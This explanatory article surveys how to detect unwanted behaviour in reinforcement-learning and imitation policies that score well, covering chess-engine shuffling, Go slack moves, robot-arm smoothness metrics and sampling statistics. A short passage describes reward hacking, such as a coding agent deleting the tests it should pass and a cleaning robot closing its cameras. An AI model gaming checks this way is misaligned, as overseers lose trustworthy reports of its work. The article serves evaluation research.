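# Finding unwanted behaviors in policies that already score well on their objective

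## How a policy can score well and still behave badly

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it observes. Game players, robot controllers and language-model agents (language models that carry out tasks by using tools) all have one. It is usually a neural network that developers train by reinforcement learning. During training, the system acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. Developers then judge the policy by a number such as its win rate or the share of tasks it completes, which measures only outcomes. A policy can reach the right outcome almost every time and still waste effort, hesitate, take shortcuts its developers would object to, or fail badly in a situation the test did not include.

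In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) used language models to write policies as Python programs that drive a car around a simulated track. Each program's score was the percentage of the track that the car covered. On one track, two programs both scored 100, but one followed a smooth line much like a human driver's, while the other ran far off the track at the last turn and finished only after a large correction. This difference didn't affect the score, but it is obvious in a drawing of the two paths.

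The program that drove badly came from a method in which the language model saw the code of earlier programs and a short description of each, while scores decided which programs survived. The other program came from Hu and colleagues' method, which also gave the model a picture of each run. This is one chosen pair on one track, so it doesn't show how often programs with perfect scores drive badly. On ten test tracks, programs from the method without pictures averaged 79.3, and those from the method with pictures averaged 96.4. This fits Hu and colleagues' suspicion that programs that drive badly despite a perfect score do worse on new tracks, but the averages don't separate out the programs that leave the road.

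### Objective and success metric

Suppose a robot has to reach a door. Its policy turns each camera image into a movement. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with observations, actions and results in order. For a language-model agent, it consists of messages, tool calls and tool outputs, and is usually called a transcript. The objective is what training maximizes, and the success metric is the number people use to judge finished runs.

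Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and nothing before that. In one run it walks straight there in 20 steps. In another it wanders, turns back twice and arrives after 60. If the success metric is whether the robot reached the door, both runs score 1.

A robot that goes directly to its goal in 20 steps and one that wanders for 60 steps before reaching it both count as successes, but the objective may score them differently. Many objectives discount later rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step that passes before it arrives. The discounted total is the return. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and the factor is 0.99, the direct run has a return of 0.99^20, or about 0.82, and the wandering run has a return of 0.99^60, or about 0.55. Training therefore favors the shorter route, although the success rate would not show whether the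 robot learned it. With no discount, both returns are 1, so neither the return nor the success rate reflects the wasted steps. Discounting penalizes only delay, so a robot that scrapes along the wall and arrives in 20 steps also has a return of about 0.82.

The racing simulator has a similar gap between its standard reward and the score used to select programs. The reward divides 1,000 points among the track's tiles and subtracts 0.1 for every frame, so a 50-frame detour lowers it by 5 points. Hu and colleagues selected their programs by track completion alone, which does not penalize the same detour.

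Unwanted behavior here means anything a policy does that its makers or users would object to but the success metric does not penalize. The wandering robot shows a common kind, dithering, in which a policy hesitates, reverses or repeats actions without making progress toward the goal.

### Three causes

Sometimes policies that behave differently earn the same return, and training may settle on any of them. If a chess engine's only objective is to win, a quick mate and a slow one have equal value, so the engine can end up delaying games it has already won. A coding agent that passes the tests by trial and error gets the same score as one that located the fault directly. Carmel and Katz (2023) point out in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* that two models with similar rewards can behave quite differently.

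The difficulty of identifying a policy depends on where it differs from the alternatives. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) constructs a hard case. A starting point leads at random into one of M corridors, and every action earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal. Each of M candidate policies takes an odd action in its own corridor and behaves normally in the others. An auditor may ask what the policy would do at any point, but the answer reveals the odd action only if the auditor has picked the right corridor. After n questions, the chance of naming the policy correctly is at most (n + 1)/M. With 1,000 corridors, being right 95% of the time takes at least 949 questions.

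Shihab and colleagues built this example to be difficult, and they note that having many equally good policies does not by itself make auditing hard. If each answer reveals a lot about the policy, a few questions are enough. They also prove that the set of candidates shrinks when the objective includes a term that ties the policy to a trusted reference with known good behavior.

A different cause is a reward that measures the wrong thing, so training pushes the policy toward the bad behavior. This is usually called reward hacking, which *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines as earning high reward without completing the intended task. For example, a coding agent might delete the tests it should pass. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to developers having to reduce a complex goal to a single number or a pass/fail check. Under strong optimization, a higher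 score then no longer means that the policy better meets the goal (Goodhart's law). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists classic cases, including a cleaning robot that closes its cameras because its reward depends on not seeing any mess, and a racing agent that spins in circles collecting points and never finishes the race.

Hu and colleagues call their off-track program reward hacking too, which seems a stretch because nothing in the comparison shows that running wide raised the completion score. Indifference explains the case at least as well. The distinction matters in practice because more training on the same reward tends to strengthen a behavior that earns reward, while one that earns nothing may come or go by chance.

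Finally, the situations that trigger bad behavior may be rare in testing. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues (*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*) studied agents that navigate 3D mazes at a human level on average. They searched over maze layouts and found surprisingly simple ones in which the agents never reached the goal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) warn that a model can look safe in a small trial and then give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. If a failure occurs once in a million requests, a trial of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of showing it, while a billion requests will produce about a thousand cases.

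### Four ways of looking

Trajectory inspection means reading or watching individual runs to see how the result came about. People or language models can do it. It requires almost no prior knowledge, because a viewer can notice something nobody thought to look for, but the runs must be presented in a form that makes the behavior visible. For the racing task, Hu and colleagues drew the car's path on a map of the whole track and marked the car's field of view at regular intervals, so that crowded marks indicate slow driving. The form made some difference in a test on a moon-landing game, where they asked a language model to improve existing programs. The best program improved by 1.18% when the model had no record of the runs, by 3.64% when it had the lander's coordinates as text, and by 4.39% when it had an image and instructions to analyze it.

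Behavior mining extracts recurring patterns from many runs by counting, clustering, comparing or classifying them. The analyst has to choose which features to compute. Carmel and Katz, for instance, have an expert label pairs of situation and action as desirable or undesirable and supply candidate features, such as the latest reading, the difference between two readings or an average over several. An algorithm then builds a decision tree, a chain of yes/no questions about those features, that separates the desirable pairs from the undesirable ones. Mining can cover far more runs than anyone could watch, but it finds only patterns that show up in the chosen features. For example, counting steps would reveal the wandering robot but not the one that scrapes the wall.

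Anomaly detection automatically flags runs or policies that differ from a reference taken as normal, typically a collection of earlier runs or a trusted policy. It needs no description of the fault, but it can fail when the fault is common in the reference. If the robot wandered in most of the reference runs, the detector will treat wandering as normal and may flag a direct walk to the door.

Red-teaming is a search for inputs, opponents or situations that bring out bad behavior. The searcher must be able to say what counts as failure, which is easy for a walking robot falling over and much harder for something vague like clumsiness. A high attack success rate can also mislead. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that if a procedure draws out harmful behavior 90% of the time from safe and unsafe models alike, its success is no evidence of whether the tested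 model is safe.

### How many runs, and how good a detector

Prevalence is the share of runs in which a behavior occurs. If it is p, the probability that n independent runs all miss the behavior is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this probability falls to 5% when n ≈ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p. A 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once therefore requires about 300 runs if it occurs in one run in 100, and about 3,000 if it occurs in one in 1,000.

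Statisticians also use the formula in reverse, as the "rule of three". *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives it as an interval from 0 to −log(α)/n for an event that never appeared in n observations, where 1 − α is the confidence level. If a behavior never appears in 3,000 runs, its prevalence is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. This bound applies to one behavior at a time. Someone who looks for 20 unrelated behaviors, each with a 95% chance of turning up, will see all of them only about 36% of the time. The runs must also be independent and resemble real use, so replaying one starting position 3,000 times does not justify the bound.

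A test that finds no instances of a behavior is weak evidence when the behavior is rare. Kaur considers how well a test of 520 prompts separates a model with a certain rate of harmful answers from one with half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, seeing no harmful answers multiplies the odds that the tested model is the worse one by about 0.07, which is strong evidence that it is the better one. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, and the tester learns very little.

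In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid whose task was to stand without falling. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, they needed over 300,000 random episodes, more than the humanoid's entire training. In a related comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 had not fallen by the end of random testing, and the researchers had no way to rank them.

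To guide the search, they trained a second network on the falls of earlier, less capable versions of the policy and used it to pick starting poses likely to cause a fall. Finding a fall then took a median of 33 episodes. The method depends on the finished policy failing in ways related to the failures of earlier versions, which held for the humanoid but may not hold for other policies.

This kind of search visits dangerous situations on purpose, so it finds failures but distorts their frequency. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for language models. Red-teaming produces examples of a rare behavior but doesn't show how common it is, and random sampling, which would show that, produces too few examples. Uesato and colleagues found failures and still estimated their frequency by weighting each fall to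 correct for how much the search had favored its starting pose. This let them estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three from 15,000 episodes, where random testing needed 510,000.

To study needlessly long answers, Eshra and colleagues draw a batch of prompts, keep those with the longest answers, generate variations whose answers are at least as long, and repeat. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round gives the probability of answers that long. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach one in a thousand. The procedure needs as few as 200 evaluations, but it relies on a graded measure such as length, which a yes-or-no outcome such as a humanoid falling doesn't provide. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't predict rates in everyday use.

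In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) separate a sample-size problem from an auditing problem. The sample has to be large enough for the behavior to occur, and then a person or an automatic detector has to recognize it. They set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misaligned behavior at about 0.003% of traffic. By the 3/p rule, observing a single occurrence at that rate takes about 100,000 conversations. That is far more than people can read, so an automatic detector has to find it.

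A detector's recall is the share of bad runs that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad. Imperfect recall raises the number of runs required from 3/p to 3/(p × recall), where p is the behavior's prevalence. For example, a behavior that occurs in one in 1,000 runs requires about 6,000 runs if the detector catches half the cases. Measuring recall is hard because it requires knowing about the bad runs that the detector missed.

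A detector's precision is lower when the behavior is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs are bad, a detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless runs will raise 495 false alarms. Its precision is then about 15%, since only 90 of the 585 runs it flags are bad.

Most detectors score each run and flag those above a threshold the user picks. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so the detector with 495 false alarms could still have an AUROC of 0.98.

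## Chess and Go programs that waste moves in won games

Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0) is an open-source chess program that learned by playing against itself on volunteers' computers. Its design follows that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go. By 2020 Leela had passed AlphaZero's published strength in chess, but people watching its games noticed that it often played strangely in won positions. It would move its pieces back and forth and delay a checkmate that a club player would have played immediately. Chess players call this shuffling, and Leela's followers also called it trolling, as if the program were toying with its opponent.

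### Why the quick win has no advantage

Leela's neural network has two main outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, a first guess at which moves are worth examining. The value output estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). The program then explores continuations in many short passes called simulations, a method known as Monte Carlo tree search. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) explains that each simulation follows the moves with the highest sum of two numbers, Q and U. Q is the average value of the positions the search has already reached through a move. U is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves the policy output favors and shrinks as the search visits a move more often. After enough simulations, most visits go to the move with the highest Q, and the program plays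 it.

This procedure doesn't depend on how long the win will take. Suppose Leela is a rook ahead and has three moves to choose from (the numbers here are invented).

| Move | Estimated chance of winning | Half-moves until mate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.990 | 10 |
| B | 0.992 | 20 |
| C | 0.991 | 50 |

If the only other possible result is a draw, Q equals the chance of winning. All three moves win against any defense, so their true value is 1, and the gaps of one or two thousandths come from errors in the network's estimates. The search picks B because B's estimate happens to have the smallest error. On the next turn the program compares a new set of nearly equal moves, and it may choose one that undoes the previous move. This can go on as long as every position still looks won.

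A contributor to the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (Brausch and others, 2020) gave the same explanation, that finding any winning line is very different from finding the shortest one. Another recalled that a version of the chess program Komodo with Monte Carlo tree search also wasted moves in endgames. Komodo's developers blamed combining that search with endgame tablebases, databases of perfect play for positions with few pieces. If the program looks up only whether a position is won, drawn or lost, all winning moves get the same value.

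Leela Chess Zero's developers at first blamed its weak endgames mainly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program chooses moves in training games (*Leela in December*, 2019). DeepMind had turned the randomness off after the first 15 moves, while Leela's training games kept it to the end. Random moves late in the game could well leave a network with a poor understanding of endgames, but they don't explain why Leela also passed over checkmates that its search had already found. According to the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lc0*, an update between versions 0.22 and 0.23.2 made the program play a checkmate whenever it saw one, where previously it could play another good move.

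### Predicting how many moves are left

That update helped only when the search could already find mate. For longer wins, the developers added a third output to the network, the moves-left head, which predicts how many half-moves remain. They wrote in Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) that it could lead the search to choose shorter wins, "hopefully reducing 'shuffling'". They also planned to use it when generating training games, so that the network itself would learn to focus on moves that make progress.

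Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* documents the rule. The program estimates how many half-moves a candidate move would take off the game, multiplies this by a slope factor, and caps the result at ±0.03. When Leela is winning, moves that shorten the game get a bonus and moves that lengthen it get a penalty. When Leela is losing, the signs are reversed to favor moves that prolong the game. A further multiplier, 1.65|Q| − 0.65Q², where Q is the program's evaluation of the position, makes the effect strongest when the result is nearly certain. The rule applies only if |Q| is above 0.8, so it has no effect in even games.

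The documentation lists the default slope as 0.00, probably because of rounding. For a final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Leela Chess Zero used 0.0027. Suppose the network predicts that the game in the table will last another 20 half-moves. With that slope, move A saves 10 of them and earns a bonus of 0.027, which raises its score from 0.990 to about 1.017. Move B saves none and stays at 0.992. Move C adds 30 half-moves, which would lower its score by 0.081 without the limit. With the limit, the score drops by only 0.03, to about 0.961. The search now favors move A, the quick mate.

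The limit also protects the win, because the bonuses of two moves can differ by at most 0.06, so speed alone can't make up for a larger gap in Q. The first settings users tried were much more aggressive. Pfannschmidt (2020), who had helped train a test network, suggested a limit of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3 in *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* and expected "much less shuffling in won positions". With a limit that high, the program could prefer a fast line with a clearly lower chance of winning.

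Version 0.26 came with a network that could predict the moves left, but many users would have seen no change at first. The default threshold was 1.0, which Q cannot exceed, so the rule had no effect unless the user changed the threshold. Version 0.28 changed the defaults. In version 0.30, the developers raised the threshold from 0 to 0.8 and made the effect set in gradually, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*.

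It is unclear whether games became shorter, or by how much. In 2021 Brian Richardson, answering a question from Hamster in *Lc0 Game Length*, wrote without giving data that the new output did not seem to add playing strength but tended to reduce the trolling. The same year, a participant on the project's mailing list regretted that Leela lacked the metrics and experiments to determine whether the change had helped. A simple test would have been to play the same won positions with the rule on and off and count the moves to mate.

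### Slack moves in Go

That discussion was about Go programs, which behave similarly. In Go, the player who controls more of the board at the end wins, and winning by half a point counts as much as winning by fifty. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, maximized only its chance of winning. When it was ahead, it often played moves that gave away points without endangering the win. Go players call such moves slack, and *KataGo* (Smith, 2021) describes slack play as the Go equivalent of Leela's trolling. A slack move in Go reduces the margin, but the board still fills up and the game ends, whereas a chess program can shuffle its pieces for a very long time.

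KataGo, which David Wu introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), is a superhuman Go program, although opponents trained specifically against it can beat it. Its objective includes a term for the final score. Smith approximates the objective as the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) plus 0.1 × arctan(margin). The arctangent rises steeply near zero and then flattens out, so a win by 5 points is worth about 1.137 and a win by 73 points about 1.156.

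Under this formula, KataGo would take very little risk to win by more points. Suppose it can win safely by 5 points, or try to win by 73 at the risk of losing by 5. The risk is worth taking only if the chance of losing is below about 0.8%. The flattening curve, like the limit on Leela's bonus, lets the program choose between nearly equal moves without giving up much safety. Smith reports that KataGo doesn't have a problem with slack play, but doesn't give a count of slack moves.

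Smith proposed something similar for chess, such as giving more credit for winning with more material or in fewer moves. Another participant objected that a large lead in territory never hurts a Go player's chances, while a chess player can have more material and still lose. A reward for material could therefore teach a chess program to capture pieces at the wrong moment. The same participant thought a reward for faster wins might be useful, as long as it didn't lower the chance of winning.

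### When a slow win becomes a draw

A slow win scores the same point as a quick one. In the 2020 thread on Leela's endgames, one contributor asked who cares whether a program with little time to think chooses a mate in 10 or a mate in 30. Another agreed that both count the same but thought a quick win was more efficient as well as better looking. Delay can also turn a win into a draw, because a chess game can be declared drawn if both sides make 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, however large one side's advantage.

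In *Policy determining quiet early opening preferences of Leela*, Laskos (2020) had Leela play 100 games from endgame positions against Fruit 2.1, a much older program. Each side had 15 seconds plus a quarter of a second per move, and neither had tablebases. Each program won 17 games, and the other 66 were drawn. Guenther Simon, another forum member, went through the games and found that Leela often reached a completely won endgame and then let it end in a fifty-move draw.

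Simon posted one of these games in full. On move 17 Leela promoted a pawn to a rook, when a queen would have been stronger, and was left with a king and rook against a lone king. Perfect play forces mate from there in at most 16 moves, but Leela made 50 moves without giving mate. Twice, Fruit's own search found a forced mate against itself, and both times Leela's next move missed it. Leela's evaluation was still +47 pawns on move 55, fell to about +5 on move 62, and reached zero on move 66, one move before the draw. By the time Leela's search detected the approaching draw, it was too late to force mate.

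The game shows that delay can prevent a win, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens. Simon estimated that this problem caused 95% of Leela's failures to win won endgames, but didn't publish a count. Simon also described the typical ending as king and rook against king and rook, which is normally a draw anyway, though the posted game has only one rook. The match used a single network and very little thinking time, and Simon wasn't sure which caused the problem. The moves-left rule was probably inactive, since it was off by default in Leela's releases at the time.

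Laskos then ran a longer test against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, using a different Leela network and 100 seconds per side plus one second per move. Laskos had seen no such obvious misses after 10 games. Ten games can rule out only a very frequent failure, since one that occurred in a quarter of games would still be absent from all ten about 6% of the time.

To save time, tournament organizers often stop a game and award the win once the programs' evaluations are lopsided enough. Simon suspected that this practice had hidden the problem from most people, because a game that would have ended in a fifty-move draw is recorded as a win before anyone sees the shuffling.

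### Testing Leela against perfect play

Endgame tablebases offer a more systematic check, because they give the correct result for every position they cover. At the University of Alberta, Haque and colleagues tested Leela on all nontrivial endings with three or four pieces, kings included. They kept only positions where a wrong move could change the result, about 20.7 million in all. They compared a strong network with a weak one from early in training, and let each choose moves both without search and with 400 simulations. Adding up their counts gives these error rates:

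| Network | Without search | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network made 714 mistakes, or about one in every 29,000 positions. More than half (423) came in endings with a king and pawn on each side.

A later paper from the same university, Sadmine, Husna and Müller's *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two programs on endings with three to five pieces, using a 1% sample of the five-piece positions. Without search, Leela chose a wrong move in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, against 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish. In won endings with queen and rook against a pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions where Stockfish erred, compared with 57.5% of those where it moved correctly. Leela was not more likely to err when the pawn was under attack.

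Neither study measures wasted moves. Both count a move as a mistake only if it changes the theoretical result, and Haque and colleagues state that the program doesn't have to choose the quickest win. By this standard, their strong network made no mistakes in 24,692 positions with king and rook against king, even without search. A program could pass this test and still draw the ending under the fifty-move rule, because a move that makes no progress still leaves a theoretically won position. Sadmine and colleagues also set the fifty-move count to zero in every position, so no position they tested was close to a draw by that rule.

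The tablebases that Haque and colleagues used contain enough information to measure waste. For each won position, they list the number of half-moves to mate if the winner mates as fast as possible and the loser delays it as long as possible. If mate is 21 half-moves away, the best move brings it to 20, and a move that leaves it 26 away wastes six half-moves. Adding up the waste over whole games would distinguish a program that mates efficiently from one that makes unnecessary moves. Haque and colleagues left this for future work, along with how often Leela would run into the fifty-move rule.

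## Robot arms that succeed with slow, hesitant or jerky motion

A robot arm that has to put a cup in a bin may stop above the cup for several seconds, take a detour, miss the cup and try again, or shake all the way to the bin. The run still counts as a success if the cup ends up in the bin before time runs out.

Researchers train many of these arms by imitation rather than by reward. A person performs the task by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation), and a network learns to predict the person's next action from the camera images and the state of the arm. The objective of matching the recorded actions usually has no term for speed or smoothness, although copying a fluent demonstrator should encourage both.

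### Why success rate dominates

Success rate is convenient because it gives one number for any task, and success can be checked automatically in a simulator or judged by eye on a real robot. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues called it the dominant metric in their field and complained that papers often reported it without the number of runs, the starting conditions or a definition of success. Two years later, NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* made a similar complaint. Success rate counts a robot that grasps the right object but drops it early as a failure, and one that completes the task with jerky, meandering or slow motion as a success.

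Slow motion can lower a robot's success rate when runs have a time limit. In RoboLab, NVIDIA's simulated benchmark, a run fails if it takes too long, so *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) warns that speeding up a robot can raise its success rate even if nothing else improves. Slow runs that finish within the limit still count as successes, and the success rate doesn't show how long they took.

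### Watching runs with a checklist

Kress-Gazit and colleagues, at Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute, describe a run that three of them watched in their own laboratory. The robot poured ice from a cup into a sink, then hesitated, moved the cup around above the table for a few seconds, put it down and tipped it over. Two of the three considered the run a failure and the third a success.

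They recommend writing the criteria down before testing. "The robot poured the ice into the sink" is too vague. A better criterion is that the robot picked up the cup, poured out all the ice and put the cup back without tipping it over. The person who designed the task should write the criteria and someone else should apply them, because a second person is more likely to notice ambiguities in the wording. When comparing policies, the tester should alternate between them without knowing which one is running.

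The evaluator also fills in a checklist of yes/no questions while watching. Some questions suit any task, such as whether the robot had an unexpected collision, and others cover the steps of a particular task. This takes little extra time on a real robot, since someone has to stand by anyway. In a pancake-flipping test, one policy completed only 4 of 23 runs, but the checklist showed that it had flipped the pancake every time and usually failed to pick it up afterward. Another policy collided with something in 2 of 17 runs, which the success rate wouldn't show.

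Some of the questions can be answered automatically. For a robot that pushes a bowl across a table, Kress-Gazit and colleagues wanted the gripper not to touch the table. They wrote a rule that the gripper must be above a set height whenever the contact sensor registers a touch. Software then scored each run. The score was positive if the run followed the rule and negative if it broke it, and its size showed by how much. One of six policies broke the rule in most of its runs.

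The checklist can distinguish between policies with similar success rates. In a test where the robot had to put an energy bar on a tray, one policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and another in 14. The first usually failed because it missed or dropped the bar. The second picked up the bar in all 20 runs, but in its six failures it carried the bar away from the tray or put it somewhere else.

A checklist covers only the behaviors its writer thought of, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend describing common and surprising failures in words, with images and videos. A yes/no answer about hesitation also doesn't record whether the robot paused for one second or ten.

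### Measuring the motion

Metrics computed from the recorded motion can measure slowness, hesitation and jerkiness, which a success score does not capture. They also let researchers compare behavior across thousands of runs instead of inspecting individual trajectories.

Path length adds up the distances between successive positions of the gripper:

L = Σ ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖

Dividing the path length L by the straight-line distance from start to goal gives 1 for a straight path and more for a detour. A straight path is often impossible, for example when the arm has to lift something over the edge of a box, so a human demonstration can be a fairer reference.

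Completion time is the duration of the run. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and it is high when the arm trembles or makes sudden corrections. Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025), in *RoboEval*, estimate it from four successive positions recorded Δt seconds apart, and average the result over the run:

jerk = ‖xₜ₊₃ − 3xₜ₊₂ + 3xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖ / Δt³

In this invented example, a gripper has to move 30 cm along a straight line. Its position is listed once per second to keep the arithmetic short, but real recordings have many positions per second.

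| Run | Positions (cm) | Path length | Time | Mean jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0, 5, 15, 25, 30 | 30 cm | 4 s | 5 cm/s³ |
| With a pause | 0, 5, 15, 15, 15, 25, 30 | 30 cm | 6 s | 12.5 cm/s³ |
| With a reversal | 0, 10, 20, 15, 20, 30 | 40 cm | 5 s | 15 cm/s³ |

Path length doesn't detect the pause, because an arm that stands still covers no distance. Completion time detects it but can't distinguish a pause from slow, steady motion. Jerk detects both faults here, but it depends heavily on speed. If an arm makes the same movement in a third of the time, its jerk is 27 times as high. *On the analysis of movement smoothness*, a 2015 paper on measuring human movement, therefore rejects plain average jerk as a measure of smoothness and accepts only versions that correct for duration and speed.

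That paper also introduced the current form of the spectral arc length, or SPARC, which robotics researchers have since adopted. It starts from the gripper's speed over time. A Fourier transform breaks this speed curve into slow and fast oscillations and gives the strength of each. In a single smooth reach, the speed rises and falls once, and the strengths drop steadily from the slow oscillations to the fast ones. If the arm stops and starts, the strengths go up and down several times, so a graph of them is a longer line. SPARC is the length of that line with a minus sign:

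SPARC = −∫ √((1/ω_c)² + (dV̂/dω)²) dω, from 0 to ω_c

Here ω is the frequency, and V̂ is the strength at that frequency divided by the strength at zero. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark, sets the cutoff ω_c at the highest frequency, up to 10 Hz, where V̂ is at least 0.05. The line then usually falls from a height of 1 to about 0.05 over a width rescaled to 1. It can't be shorter than the straight line between those points, so the best possible score is about −1.4.

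Pausing between movements lowers the score. Suppose the arm makes two identical short movements, the second starting D seconds after the first. The graph for the pair is the graph for one movement multiplied by |cos(ωD/2)|. If D is 2 seconds, the line drops to zero at 0.25 Hz, rises again, and returns to zero at 0.75 Hz. Each rise and fall makes the line longer and the score more negative. The graph should be computed from speed because zero speed marks a pause, as *Estimating Movement Smoothness From Inertial Measurement Units* explains. Zero acceleration could also mean steady motion.

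In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' bowl-pushing test, one policy's smoothness scores for the motion before the gripper first touched the bowl ranged from −2.72 to −11.13. The runs with those two scores both succeeded. In the smoother run, the robot touched the bowl almost at once and finished in 4 seconds, while in the other it moved back and forth above the bowl and took 15 seconds.

The best evidence for SPARC comes from single reaches. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a systematic review that found SPARC to be the only valid smoothness measure for reaching and grasping after a stroke. A robot that has to move three objects must stop several times even if it moves perfectly, so its SPARC will be lower than on a one-object task. Scores are therefore comparable only between runs of the same task.

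### Counting retries

Repeated grasps lengthen the path and the run, but reporting first-attempt success separately exposes them more directly. *HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a humanoid robot that had to move an object from a deep bin to a neighboring one. The paper reports how often the robot succeeded at the first attempt and how often within three attempts.

One policy learned from 35 human demonstrations alone, and another learned from the same demonstrations plus simulated runs. In some of the simulated runs, the object suddenly moved just before the grasp and the arm had to recover. Each policy had 20 trials.

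| Training data | First attempt | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations only | 70% | 70% |
| Demonstrations and simulation | 75% | 95% |

The second policy looks far better on the usual metric, with 19 successes to the first policy's 14. But 4 of those 19 needed a retry, and the policies differ by only one trial on first attempts. Most of the second policy's advantage seems to come from recovering from mistakes. That is useful, but on a production line every retry takes time and could damage something. With so few trials, even the gap in total successes could be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.09).

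### How much slower than people

Wang and colleagues built RoboEval to compare policies with human demonstrators. It has eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as lifting a tray, packing a box, turning a valve and passing an object between hands. People recorded more than 3,000 demonstrations using virtual-reality controllers. The researchers tested two small policies that learn one task at a time, ACT and Diffusion Policy, and three larger pretrained models, GR00T N1.6, X-VLA and π0.5. They tested π0.5 with two kinds of additional training.

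Across all tasks, the fastest policies took 3 to 10 times as long as people, and the policies' paths were 2 to 9 times longer. The policies also had more slips and more collisions between the robot's own arms than people, who had almost none of either.

These ratios exaggerate how slow the successful runs were. The human averages include only successful demonstrations, but the policy averages include failed runs, many of which continued until the time limit. The valve task allows a rough correction. π0.5 succeeded in 72% of its runs and averaged 528 steps, against 150 for people. A policy that never turned the valve averaged exactly 1,000 steps, which suggests that failed runs lasted to the limit. If so, π0.5's successful runs took about (528 − 0.28 × 1,000)/0.72 ≈ 344 steps, which is 2.3 times the human average, compared with an uncorrected ratio in steps of 3.5.

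The policies often had lower jerk than the human demonstrators, and ACT did on all eight tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to learned policies generating smooth sequences of actions and to people making small corrections when steering a robot remotely. Slowness is at least as good an explanation. On the valve task, ACT's runs lasted 5.6 times as long as the human ones. Slowing the same movement by that much would divide its jerk by about 175, but the measured jerk was only 3.6 times lower. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* avoids this problem by comparing smoothness between policies running at about the same speed.

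### Equal success, different motion

In *RoboEval*, π0.5 and ACT packed the box about equally often, but π0.5's paths were 2.7 times as long and its jerk was 4 times as high. Their runs lasted about the same time on average, so run time doesn't explain the difference in jerk.

Wagh and Rudrasamudram (2026), in *FRAME*, found a smaller difference in PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. They ran each of four policies for 50 episodes and measured smoothness as the average change from one movement step to the next, so lower is smoother. By this measure, VQ-BeT moved 24% less smoothly than a Diffusion Policy working from camera images, although its path was 5% shorter.

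The third comparison comes from RoboLab, which has 120 tasks such as putting particular objects in a bin. *ARC* (2026) lists results from 1,200 runs of each policy. Cosmos3-Edge and π0.5 succeeded equally often, but Cosmos3-Edge moved faster and more smoothly.

| Test | Policy | Success | Path length | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a box (Wang and colleagues) | π0.5 | 54% | 4.6 m | jerk 27.6 m/s³ |
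| | ACT | 48% | 1.7 m | jerk 6.8 m/s³ |
| PushT (Wagh and Rudrasamudram) | Diffusion Policy | 66% | 1,834 pixels | step change 2.34 |
| | VQ-BeT | 64% | 1,740 pixels | step change 2.90 |
| RoboLab (*ARC*) | Cosmos3-Edge | 28.8% | not listed | SPARC −5.46 |
| | π0.5 | 28.1% | not listed | SPARC −8.34 |

All of these averages include both successful and failed runs. In RoboLab more than 70% of the runs failed, so the SPARC scores mostly describe failed attempts. They show that the two policies behave differently, but not that one moves more smoothly when it succeeds.

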